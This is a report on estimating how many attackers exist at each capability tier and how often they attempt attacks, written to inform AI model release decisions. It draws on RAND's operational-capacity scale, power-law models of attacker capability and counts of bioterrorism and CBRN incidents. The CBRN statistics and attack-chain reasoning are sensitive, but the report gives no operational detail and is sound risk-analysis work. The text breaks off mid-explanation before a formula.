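# Estimating how many attackers exist at each capability level and how often they attempt attacks

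## What is being counted and why release decisions need it

AI developers release models in two main ways. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and people use it through a website or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters (the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does) for anyone to download, run and modify. Either kind can help someone do harm, for example by finding flaws in other people's software. Before release, the developer of a capable model, and sometimes a government, tries to judge who might misuse it. Their estimate is usually rough: a few states, some organised groups and a great many individuals.

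The developer of a hosted model can watch how people use it, limit that use and close accounts. Publishing the weights removes these controls. Users run the model on their own hardware, which makes misuse harder to monitor, according to the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. The developer also cannot recall the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single release therefore reaches every class of attacker at once, and the developer cannot choose which ones get access. It adds that the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and adapt, which favours well-resourced attackers. But a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. A release analyst therefore has to estimate how many attackers there are in every class and how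 often they attempt attacks.

AI developers seldom publish figures for how many attackers exist or how often they attempt attacks. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' published safety policies, as they stood in April 2026. OpenAI described novices with a basic technical background. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. None of the passages Zhang quotes gives a number of attackers or a rate of attempts. The makers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published no descriptions of attackers.

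### Four counts that are easy to confuse

An *actor* is a person, a group or a state agency, depending on what the source counts. RAND (2024) cites testimony in which the director of the FBI implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. An analyst could count these hackers as one actor or as 175,000, as long as the rate of attempts refers to the same unit. A *capability tier* is a class of attackers, or of operations, grouped by the skill, money and staff available to them. An *attempt* is a deliberate effort to carry out an attack or acquire the means for it, and the *attempt rate* is the number of attempts per actor per year, or per million people per year.

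Within a tier, the number of people who could attack, the number who want to, the number who try in a given year and the number of attempts that succeed can differ greatly. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the yearly chance that one person or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. Righetti started with the roughly 220 million people worldwide who have enough money to try, grouped them by education, and estimated that about 89,000 of them could succeed. The estimated yearly attempt rate was 0.3 per million among people with the most relevant doctorates, 0.03 per million among science graduates and 0.01 per million among everyone else.

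Multiplying each rate by the whole of its group gives roughly 2.6 attempts a year, nearly all of them by people who would fail. Applying even the highest rate to the 89,000 alone gives one attempt in about 37 years. Both results are "attempts per year" from the same model, and they differ about a hundredfold because they cover different people. (The first assumes that people who would fail try as often as people who would succeed, as Righetti's multiplication implies.)

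Righetti treats someone as having the goal of attacking roughly once they have put in at least a month of effort, so the model has no separate figure for people who merely want to attack. This choice is sensible because merely wanting to attack leaves little evidence, but it means that a survey of extremist sympathies can't substitute for the attempt rate.

What counts as an attempt is a matter of convention, and sources differ. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) sometimes counts an attempt only once an attack has begun. In those cases, an attacker who fails at reconnaissance or at gathering resources is left out of the number of attempts rather than recorded as a failed attempt. Righetti's criterion of a month of effort would count many such people.

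Analysts can count attempts from the start of preparation or from launch, but the success rate has to use the same starting point. Suppose 100 people begin preparing, ten launch an attack and one succeeds. The success rate is 1% of those who began or 10% of those who launched. An analyst who multiplies the 100 from one source by the 10% from another will predict ten successes instead of one.

### RAND's scale of operations

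The best-known set of tiers comes from the RAND report on the theft of AI model weights. It sorts cyber operations into five levels of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5. The scale is still in use, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints and builds on its definitions.

| Level | One operation is roughly comparable to | Time | Budget up to | Who runs such operations |
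|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 person with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; skilled hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | 1 broadly capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
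| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state support | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The second column gives the number of people in one operation, not the number of attackers at each level. RAND's definitions don't include a count of attackers for any of the five levels. They come closest at the top two, where RAND writes that the leading cyber nations "can" mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year and that OC5 covers a "handful" of operations. The OC4 figure describes capacity, and RAND doesn't specify whether it applies to each nation or to all of them combined. Elsewhere, RAND cites a newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, but doesn't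 sort them by level.

The scale also classifies operations, so one actor can appear at several levels. A capable criminal group operates at OC3 when it attacks a chosen target and at OC2 when it looks for easy ones. A leading state runs a few OC5 operations and many more at OC4. Murray and colleagues, whose nine cyber risk models use the scale, avoid this overlap by defining an OC3 actor as one that performs at most OC3 operations. This assigns each actor to one level, but a state classed as OC5 still carries out most of its operations at lower levels. It is probably safest to list an actor at every level where it operates and to count each operation once.

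RAND built the scale for defenders, which limits what can be inferred from it. Insiders share a level with criminal syndicates because defending against them takes a comparable investment, although a disgruntled employee has far less money and far more access. Their shared level does not imply that the two attack equally often. RAND also describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, with each level including the capacities of those below it.

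### From counts to expected attacks

The counts come together in one formula:

**Expected successful attacks per year = the sum, over all tiers, of (actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success per attempt)**

Expected harm per year is each tier's result multiplied by the harm from one success, summed across tiers. *Uplift* is the increase that access to an AI model causes in the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate or the harm per success. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats breaking harm into these factors as one of two main approaches in a small field. The other uses a network of linked probabilities to set risk thresholds.

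*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker separately because AI can affect each differently. It can lead more people to attack, and it can let each attacker work faster. An analyst could instead estimate the total number of attempts directly, without multiplying the two.

An invented example with two tiers shows how the formula behaves. Tier A consists of many individuals, and Tier B consists of a few organised groups.

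| | Actors | Attempts per actor per year | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier A | 100,000 people | 1 per million | 0.1 | 1% | 0.001 |
| Tier B | 50 groups | 0.002 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.02 |
| Tier A with the model | 100,000 people | 1 per million | 0.1 | 30% | 0.03 |

At first, each tier makes one attempt every ten years, and Tier B accounts for nearly all the danger because its attempts are twenty times as likely to succeed. Then a model raises Tier A's chance of success to 30%. Tier A now produces 0.03 successes a year, more than Tier B's 0.02. The total rises from 0.021 successes a year to 0.05, or from one in about 48 years to one in 20.

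The model could raise Tier A's chance of success thirtyfold because that chance was so low to begin with. No model could raise Tier B's more than fivefold, since that would already make every attempt succeed. This difference explains the worry about novices, but the result depends heavily on the attempt rate. With the model's help, Tier A reaches 0.3 if one person in 100,000 tries each year, but only 0.003 if one in ten million does, which leaves it well behind Tier B. Errors in the other factors also change the result proportionally. Tier B still causes the greater expected harm if a success by an organised group does more than one and a half times the damage of a success by an individual.

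The example also holds the attempt rate fixed, which may understate the risk from the model, because people may try more often once they think they can succeed. In the scenario where AI gives strong help, Righetti doubles the attempt rate for the two groups without specialist doctorates. Doubling Tier A's rate would raise it to 0.06.

An expected number is an average over many possible years. If attacks occur independently, the chance of seeing no successes in 20 years is 37% at a rate of 0.05 successes a year and 66% at the original rate of 0.021. An analyst who saw none in that time would learn little about which rate was true.

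### Marginal risk

A release decision depends on *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds beyond what attackers could already do with other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed assessing it for open models by identifying the threat, establishing the risk and defences that exist without such models, and only then looking for evidence of an increase. Studies that omit some of these steps may be sound within their scope, but on their own they do not show that open models have increased the risk. Two years later Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with what was already available.

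Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and people who use the term disagree about which baseline to use. In their cyber models, Murray and colleagues measure it from a world in which attackers get no significant benefit from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) measures it from the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. In the two-tier example, the first baseline gives an increase of 0.029 successes a year. If attackers can already download another model that lifts Tier A's success rate to 25%, Tier A already accounts for 0.025 successes a year before the new release, and the second baseline gives an increase of only 0.005.

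For a single release, the second baseline is the right one, since withholding the new model would not remove the old one. But the safety report points out that small increases can compound over successive releases. Six models that each add five percentage points to Tier A's success rate would each add 0.005 successes a year, which might look tolerable. Together they would add 0.03, more than Tier B's whole contribution. A developer who compares each model only with the previous one will miss this total.

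### Where the numbers come from, and their ranges

For events with a long record, such as ransomware attacks, analysts can start from a *base rate*, which is how often the event has happened in a defined population and period, before any adjustment. Deliberate epidemics lack such a record, so analysts estimate their rate from a *reference class*, a set of comparable events, or through *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining numbers and ranges from specialists. Righetti used both, and drew on a survey of 46 subject experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records.

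Estimates of this kind usually come with a *90% interval*, a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If estimators judge their own uncertainty well, about ninety of every hundred such ranges will contain the true value. The range reflects the estimator's uncertainty, not the chance variation that would make the number of attacks differ from year to year even if everyone knew the rate exactly. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two.

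The ranges can be very wide. Righetti's interval for the number of people who could succeed is 23,000 to 405,000. The interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4%, a seventyfold range, with a central estimate of 0.15%.

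## Models of how capability is spread across attackers

When nobody has counted attackers by capability, an analyst can assume how capability is distributed among them and work out which attackers would succeed most often. The best-known model of this kind is in *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020), which compares the risk of a biological attack from the many actors with few resources to the risk from the few with large resources. In the model, which group poses the greater risk depends on how many separate steps an attack requires.

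### How the model works

In the model, each actor has a single quantity, power, that represents everything that helps the actor succeed. Power follows a power law, so each time the level of power doubles, the number of actors at or above it falls by the same fraction. City sizes roughly follow the same pattern, with many towns and very few large cities. To succeed, an actor must pass all N steps of an attack. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for very weak actors, climbs through the middle of the range and levels off near certainty.

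Many formulas have these shapes. A simple set that satisfies the assumptions is:

**Actors with power x or more: A(x) = A₁ ÷ xᵃ**

**Chance of passing one step: p(x) = xᵏ ÷ (xᵏ + dᵏ)**

**Chance of completing the attack: S(x) = p(x)ᴺ**

Here x is an actor's power, scaled so that the weakest actor has a power of 1, and A₁ is the total number of actors. The exponent a sets how quickly the number of actors falls as power rises. At a = 1, doubling the power halves the number of actors. The difficulty d is the power at which an actor has an even chance of passing a step, and k sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. If all actors try equally often, the expected number of successes from actors near power x is proportional to p(x)ᴺ ÷ xᵃ. Both the numerator and the denominator grow with power, so the likely perpetrator depends on which grows faster.

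### Seven steps or three

Take two types of actor: 100,000 weak ones with a power of 1, and ten strong ones with a power of 10,000. These numbers fit a power law with a = 1. Let d be 100 and k be ½. A weak actor then passes each step 1 time in 11, and a strong actor passes 10 times in 11. If every actor tries once, the expected successes are:

| Steps | By 100,000 weak actors | By ten strong actors | Strong actors' share |
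|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.005 | 5.1 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 50% |
| 3 | 75 | 7.5 | 9% |

Each step multiplies the strong actors' advantage by ten, so it takes four steps to offset the weak actors' 10,000-fold advantage in numbers. More generally, Sandberg and Nelson found that if an attack did happen, the perpetrator would probably be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. They also found that weak actors can quickly overtake strong ones as the number of steps falls. In the example, going from seven steps to three barely helps the strong actors, who were already likely to succeed, but raises the weak actors' successes almost 15,000-fold.

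The second result is relevant to AI models that make some steps easier. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) applied it to ESM3, a protein-design model whose smallest version has open weights, in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps in a standard chain easier, which they took to mean that the chain is effectively shorter. They describe these judgements as subjective and don't estimate how much easier each step would become.

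The result depends on that missing estimate. Suppose a model helps only weak actors, and only at four of the seven steps. If it doubles their chance of passing each of those steps, their expected successes rise from 0.005 to 0.08, and strong actors still account for nearly all successes. If it raises the chance at each of those steps from 1 in 11 to 1 in 2, weak actors' expected successes reach 4.7, almost level with the strong actors' 5.1. The chain is effectively reduced to three steps only if the model makes the other four trivial. The number of steps a model helps with is therefore weak evidence that novices have become the main danger.

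The two-type example also leaves out actors of intermediate power. Under the formulas, the actors who contribute most across the whole range of power are those whose chance of passing a step equals 1 − a ÷ (kN). That chance is 71% with seven steps and 33% with three, corresponding to powers of 625 and 25. The likeliest perpetrator is therefore 25 times weaker with the shorter chain, but still much more powerful than the weakest actors, who contribute most only when the chain has two steps or fewer. An analyst who compares lone individuals with major states and skips the organised groups between them could miss the tier that contributes most.

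Help that makes every step easier by the same factor has a different effect from help that removes steps. Cutting d to a tenth is equivalent to giving every actor ten times the power. With seven steps and a = 1, expected successes would rise about tenfold, and the most likely perpetrator would have a tenth as much power as before.

### What the results depend on

Nobody has measured the exponent a on attackers. Researchers have fitted power laws to deaths per attack, but those describe the results of attacks, not attackers' abilities. Head counts of trained people cover only one component of power. This gap matters because small changes in the exponent produce large changes in the ranking. At a = 1.5, the ten strong actors would face 10 million weak ones, and it would take six steps rather than four to cancel the difference in numbers. At a = 2, they would face a billion, and the weak actors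 would still lead tenfold with seven steps. Sandberg and Nelson's general pattern still holds, since a shorter chain always favours the weak, but the number of steps at which strong actors overtake weak ones is very uncertain.

Treating power as one quantity causes a different problem, because money, skill, staff, patience and access don't always come together, as with the disgruntled employee on RAND's scale. Suppose that ten of the 100,000 weak actors have unusual talent or access and pass each step as reliably as the strong actors do. They would produce as many successes as the entire strong tier. An analyst who sorts actors by budget or academic degree would leave those ten among the weak and conclude that the weak tier was harmless. When an attack has many steps, the estimate for a large tier depends mostly on its most capable members, and an analyst can infer little about them from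 the tier's average.

Sandberg and Nelson also treat the steps as independent, so passing one doesn't change an actor's chance of passing the next. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes a way to set risk limits for AI models, avoids this assumption by defining each step's probability as the chance that an attacker who has passed all the earlier steps will pass this one. The product of these probabilities is then exactly the chance of passing every step.

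The analyst still has to estimate those conditional chances, which are probably higher than the average actor's because people who pass the early steps tend to be more capable or persistent. In the extreme case, 1 in 11 weak actors could pass every step while the rest pass none. The pass rate at the first step would be the same as before, but about 9,000 of the 100,000 weak actors would complete the attack, however many steps it had. Real attackers presumably fall somewhere between this case and independence, so assuming independence tends to understate the danger from weak actors, and the error grows with the number of steps.

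### One very hard step

The steps of a real attack differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson found that in such chains the hardest step is the main limit on what actors can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies this finding to AI and concludes that even very large help with the informational stages of an attack may do little to raise the overall chance of success while the physical stages remain very hard. For example, raising the chance of completing an informational step from 1 in 11 to certainty makes success 11 times as likely, but if the overall chance was one in a billion, it rises only to about one in 90 million. The paper's scheme includes no test aimed at the final stage, however, so a developer who relied on it would have no direct sign that this stage had become easier.

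Montague takes the point about hard steps much further in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), arguing that one late stage of testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as the stages before it, and that only a well-resourced actor could get through it. Montague also argues that advances in AI would not remove the obstacle, because the attacker lacks real-world data, which no amount of computing can replace. The argument covers only attacks with very high consequences that depend on newly developed technology. It rests on reasoning about how technologies develop, and the multipliers are not measurements.

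Montague presents this as an objection to Sandberg and Nelson, whom he reads as saying that weak actors make up most of the danger. Their result for a long chain is the opposite, which agrees with Montague. The disagreement is about the future. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, weak actors overtake strong ones if easier steps keep dropping out of the chain, but Montague expects that they never will if one step stays extremely hard. Montague also reports that Sandberg and Nelson had allowed for this, noting that one step much harder than the rest might invalidate their conclusion.

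A harder step makes every actor less likely to succeed, but difficulty alone does not determine which type of actor produces more successes. If six of the seven steps become trivial for the two types of actor described earlier, and the last becomes 10,000 times as hard, a weak actor passes that step about 1 time in 1,000 and a strong actor 1 time in 11. If each actor tries once, the weak actors still produce about 100 successes and the strong ones about 0.9.

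That requires the chance to fall much more sharply as power declines. If k for the hard step is 2 instead of ½, a weak actor's chance drops to about 1 in a trillion and a strong actor's to 1 in 10,000. The strong actors then lead by a factor of 10,000.

Montague gives a reason to expect a sharp drop. Development runs in cycles, and in each one the actor must wait for the results of the last and repeat the expensive testing. A step that an actor must pass several times counts as several steps. Even with k at ½, having to pass the hard step three times would put the strong actors about 75-fold ahead, if the passes are independent. The sharpness of the drop therefore depends on whether a small actor could get through that stage by luck or a shortcut, or whether it requires a sustained programme. Montague argues that it requires a programme, and that an actor who tried to skip the testing would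 most likely fail. That is plausible for a typical attempt, but less reassuring when very many people might try and the analyst needs to know about the rare exception.

### Who would want to attack

All the figures so far assume that strong and weak actors try equally often. With seven steps, the ten strong actors lead by a factor of 1,000, so each weak actor would have to try 1,000 times as often as a strong one for the weak group to catch up. With four steps, the two groups are equal, so the group whose members try more often leads.

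The evidence is mixed on whether more capable actors are more willing to attack. Among individuals, Righetti's estimates imply that people with the most relevant doctorates attempt attacks thirty times as often as the general public. States are more capable still, but Montague argues that they broadly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. Lone individuals may be willing to attack but lack the means. That leaves ideologically driven organisations that are large enough to pay for a programme but small enough to escape notice, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, one of Montague's examples. This argument, too, points to the middle of the capability range.

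A post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, uses judgement instead of a model to divide up the risk of biological catastrophes that would kill a substantial fraction of humanity. It assigns about 5% of the risk (range 1–10%) to accidents by well-intentioned scientists, 15% (5–25%) to state weapons programmes and 80% (65–95%) to non-state attackers. The split leaves out AI systems acting on their own.

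The author says the numbers rest on "vibes and heuristics" and should not be taken too literally. They reflect the author's view that biological terrorism has been rare and mostly ineffective because of the limits of technology. The author thinks many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means became widely available, as AI might make them. By contrast, the author expects states to be about as reluctant to use such a weapon as to start a nuclear war. Accidental or unauthorised release accounts for more than 80% of the state share, so attacks ordered by a government make up less than 3% of the total.

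This split is compatible with Sandberg and Nelson's long-chain result, though it looks like the reverse. The 80% is a forecast for a world in which the means have spread, which corresponds to a shorter chain. "Non-state" is also a much wider category than "weak", since it includes large, wealthy organisations, so the 80% is not the share of lone individuals. Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since argued that the focus on a lone terrorist leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined" (quoted in Al Mauroni, *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*).

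The split contains no attack rate, so it isn't enough to determine whether a release is safe. But it affects how much a given uplift would matter. If a release doubled the risk from non-state attackers and changed nothing else, total risk would rise by 80% under this split, but by only 20% if non-state attackers accounted for a fifth of the risk.

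## Databases of terrorist attacks and plots

A model like Sandberg and Nelson's needs an attempt rate for each kind of actor. The most direct evidence for these rates is the record of past attacks and plots, which researchers have compiled in several databases. The totals depend heavily on which cases the analyst counts. For biological weapons, the same database can yield 130 attempts or 13.

### The Global Terrorism Database

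The largest collection is the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), run by START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. It holds more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, according to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021). It covers only non-state actors, so it contains nothing on the most capable tier. It is also limited to attacks that were attempted. According to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it includes failed attacks but excludes plots that police break up beforehand and threats with no action behind them. Someone who spends a year trying to obtain a weapon and then gives up is therefore not counted.

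START also codes each case against three tests: whether the act had a political, economic, religious or social goal, whether it was meant to coerce or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims, and whether it fell outside legitimate warfare. Users can filter by these tests to suit their own definition of terrorism. The second test matters for catastrophic risk because an attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible, but not to coerce or send a message to anyone else, would fail it.

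Trends in the GTD are hard to interpret because the way the data were collected changed. Until 1997, a private intelligence firm recorded attacks on index cards as they happened (the cards for 1993 were later lost). Researchers compiled the data for 1998 to 2007 later, after some news sources had disappeared. In 2008 they began recording attacks as they happened, and in 2012 they improved their methods. START warns that jumps in the data at those dates may partly reflect these changes.

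The GTD's data end in 2020. START lost its funding partway through collecting the 2021 data, so the database does not cover the years in which AI chatbots came into wide use.

### The CBRN Event Database

START's second collection covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and is called the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database. An earlier version held 517 events from 1990 to 2017, according to *Pick Your POICN*. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counted 593 from 1990 to 2024. Plots often become public years later, so some of the additions are old cases, and the counts for recent years will probably grow too. START last updated the database on 31 December 2024, according to its *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*.

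This database includes plots that police stopped or attackers abandoned. Of its 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and the other 309 ended earlier. The GTD's rule would therefore remove more than half of the events. It would remove nearly four-fifths of the biological cases, since only 28 of the about 132 events involving a biological agent were attacks or attempted attacks.

Because the data come entirely from public sources, without interviews or classified files, they are skewed towards countries with open courts. The United States accounts for 21% of events. China accounts for 24 events, 22 of them from 1998, when the government reported a series of attacks by one group.

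A few groups also account for much of the activity. Binder traces the three main surges in attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of all attacks took place during an active insurgency. Dividing attempts by the number of actors would give an average well below the rate of these groups and probably well above everyone else's.

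The share of plots that reach an attack is also a poor measure of skill. It is 22 out of 22 for anti-abortion extremists and 2 out of 22 for the far right. It is more likely that abandoned anti-abortion plots never came to light, while police caught far-right plotters early, than that anti-abortion extremists were so much more competent.

The database is weakest on the attackers' capabilities. A companion database covers 541 people who used or tried to use CBRN weapons, but the researchers could establish the education of only 148. Of those, 54, or just over a third, had some postgraduate education. The share among all 541 may well be lower, since a news report is more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one. Binder concludes that these actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills.

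### Why the same database gives 48 and 13

Righetti used the CBRN database to estimate how often people who try to obtain such a weapon succeed:

| Cases | Attempts | Recorded as successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CBRN weapons | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| By individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Biological weapons | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Biological weapons, by individuals | 48 | 10 | 21% |

The third column probably counts attacks, although Righetti describes it as successes in obtaining a weapon. The figures are close to Binder's 284 attacks and 28 biological attacks, and Binder's table uses the heading "success" for the share of events that were attacks. If the column does count attacks, someone who obtained a biological agent but was arrested before using it counts as a failure, and the true share who obtained one is higher than 20%.

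Elsewhere in the same report, Righetti counts only 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024. The database has 48 such cases, but an appendix explains that he removed the 35 labeled "toxin" because he was estimating the risk of a deliberate epidemic. A toxin, such as ricin, is a poison produced by a living thing. It can kill the people exposed to it, but it cannot spread from one person to another.

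An analyst estimating how many individuals have sought any biological weapon should use 48, but one estimating how many sought something that might spread should start from 13, the count without toxins. Using 13 lowers the attempt rate by almost three-quarters. Excluding toxins affects the count of individuals more than the count of groups, because toxins make up 73% of the individual cases but only about half of all biological events.

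Even 13 is not a count of people who tried to cause an epidemic, because some living agents do not spread between people either. Rose Hadshar, whose work Righetti cites, instead reviewed organisations that had pursued CBRN weapons and judged which would have chosen a pandemic agent if the technology had been available to them. Between 1970 and 2024 she found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, and put the expected number at about 2.5. Her question is more useful for deciding whether to release an AI model, since the model might change which technologies such groups can use, but her answer depends on guesses about what they would have done.

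A looser inclusion rule gives a higher count. Binder's companion database counts people instead of events, includes ordinary criminals and goes back to 1932. It lists 245 people who pursued or used biological agents.

### Carus's case histories

W. Seth Carus, an American specialist in biological weapons, compiled case histories of terrorism and ordinary crime in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*. Righetti reports that Carus found 14 cases in the twentieth century of terrorists interested in biological weapons, eight of whom acquired them.

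The CBRN database has about nine times as many biological cases as the case histories in a third of the time, but the two sources count differently. The database lists plots and attacks separately, so one persistent group can account for many entries, whereas a single case history can cover everything a group did. The higher count therefore doesn't mean that bioterrorism surged after 1990, and an analyst can't get an attempt rate by dividing the events in one source by the actors in the other.

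The success rates also differ, at 57% for Carus and 20% for the database. Righetti expects 57% to be too high, because a terrorist who acquires a weapon is easier to notice than one who tries and fails. The rates may also measure different things, since Carus counted acquisitions as successes and the database probably counted attacks. Carus's figure is based on only 14 cases, so its 90% interval runs from about a third to four-fifths.

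### Crimes without an ideology

The CBRN Event Database leaves out most attacks that have no ideological motive. For example, according to Binder, it omits four of the five toxin attacks on US presidents since 2012 because they were plainly criminal.

Looking only at ideological cases also excludes the most lethal and most skilled lone attackers. Binder's database of people includes 12 individuals whose CBRN attacks each killed five or more people, with 203 deaths in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Sophisticated work with biological agents was extremely rare, and the cases Binder found were all crimes involving insiders.

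There is little reason to make this exclusion for a release decision, because a model that helps a terrorist would also help a poisoner with a grudge against an employer. START has begun a separate database of criminal cases, but it is a prototype with 71 events, most of them from 2014 to 2023.

### Ricin and the plots nobody records

Public counts can fall far short of the true number of incidents, as with ricin. Righetti found about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century in a Wikipedia list, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he interviewed felt strongly that the true rate was above ten a year, more than thirty times as high. One reason for such a gap is that state and local police have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves, and they may choose not to publicise them.

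Some of the missing cases are public, however. About 20 of the 71 events in START's criminal database involved ricin, and 62% of all its events took place in the United States. If the same share of the ricin cases did, about 12 were American, or roughly one a year. A better search of public sources would then raise the rate about fourfold and still leave a gap of at least eightfold.

Part of the remaining gap may exist because the specialists were estimating how many people a year intend to use ricin, and some of those people may never do anything that police or reporters would call an incident. The specialists' figure is also an impression, and Righetti gives no data to support it. Applying the thirtyfold ratio to other weapons would require separate evidence, since ricin cases may be unusually common or unusually easy to hush up.

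Abandoned plots are especially relevant to AI because a capable model might most help people who wanted to carry out an attack but gave up when it proved too hard. Binder found 32 CBRN plots that are known to have been abandoned, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by Islamic State dropped a chemical plot, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, failed, and returned to a chemical plot before police stopped it. Binder suggests that many people who carried out conventional attacks may first have considered CBRN weapons, but nobody has shown this.

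The number of recorded plots depends on police work as well as on attackers, so a rise in foiled plots can mean more plotting, better policing or both. In the CBRN database, the number of stopped and abandoned plots rose and fell with enforcement, and lagged one to two years behind Islamic State's attacks.

### The latest totals

Europol, the EU's police agency, includes foiled plots in its count of attacks. Its *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) lists 45 attacks in ten member states in 2025, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives a breakdown of them. The figures for 2024 come from Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025).

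| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 34 | 22 | −35% |
| Failed | 5 | 3 | −40% |
| Foiled | 19 | 20 | +5% |
| Total, by Europol's rule | 58 | 45 | −22% |
| Completed and failed only, as in the GTD | 39 | 25 | −36% |

Attacks fell by 36%, or by 22% including foiled plots, whose number hardly changed. Member states also arrested 486 people for terrorist offences in 2025, more than ten for every attack. Many of these offences don't have to involve planning an attack, so the number of arrests doesn't measure the number of attempts.

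Europol relies on each country's legal classification, so it can count an act as terrorism in one country but not a similar act in another. It gives the example of the Com network, a loose set of online groups that encourage extreme violence. Some member states have classified incidents linked to the network as terrorism, but other such incidents may have been recorded as ordinary crime.

A START database of American cases shows how much a broad definition can raise the count. It includes foiled plots, school shootings, premeditated hate crimes and some workplace violence. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* excludes people who made threats but took no steps towards an attack. START's *June News* still reports 2,976 events from 2023 to 2025, almost 1,000 a year, and 26% of the events caused casualties. Much of the difference from Europol's 45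 must come from the definition, although the United States may well also have more such violence than the EU.

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) is the best-known global source. Terrorism killed 5,582 people in 2025, 28% fewer than the year before, and the number of attacks fell by nearly 22%, according to HSToday's *Terrorist Attacks Decline Globally but Violence Surges Across Western Countries*. Deaths in North America and Europe rose sharply over the same period. The index once used the GTD, as Diplomatic Courier noted, but now uses TerrorismTracker, a database kept by the risk-intelligence firm Dragonfly. Readers who compare figures from before and after that change can mistake a difference between the databases for a trend.

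### Why the totals say little about the worst attacks

Most terrorist attacks use guns and bombs, so a change in the frequency of the worst kind of attack would barely affect the totals. The CBRN Event Database records 546 deaths from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 35 years, or about 16 a year. If that rate doubled, worldwide terrorism deaths would rise by about 0.3%. Biological attacks happen less than once a year, and all those since 2011 have used toxins. Attempts to cause an epidemic could become ten times as common without noticeably changing the global count of attacks.

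The totals can also mislead readers about where the danger lies. Righetti estimates that, even without help from future AI systems, epidemics started by lone attackers would kill an average of about 2,000 people a year, with no deaths in nearly all years and millions in a few. That average is more than a third of all terrorism deaths in 2025, although this type of attack has never happened.

Conventional attacks show that many people are willing to kill strangers, and the Sydney plot shows that some attackers will change weapons when one proves too difficult. But an estimate for the highest-harm tier depends on what share of violent people would choose a biological weapon if it became easier to make, and the attack totals do not measure that share.

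The absence of epidemics caused by lone attackers is also weak evidence of how likely they are. If the yearly chance of one had been 1.4% since 1990, the top of Righetti's range, the probability of seeing none in 35 years would have been 61%, compared with 99% at the bottom of the range.

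## Estimating what the records miss

A database can't list a plot that nobody reported, but the pattern of recorded cases can suggest how many are missing. The methods for this come from biology, medicine and operations research. They all rely on assumptions that attackers often break, but in many cases an analyst can tell whether the resulting estimate will be too high or too low.

### Two overlapping lists

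Biologists count fish by catching some, marking them, letting them go and checking what share of a second catch carries the mark. This method, capture–recapture, also works with two lists of offenders. Suppose that a police list has 40 names, a list compiled from newspapers has 30, and 12 names are on both. The police list then contains 40% of the newspaper list. If the newspapers noticed a fair sample of all offenders, the police list also contains 40% of all offenders, so there are about 100. For short lists, statisticians prefer a slightly corrected formula, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared names:

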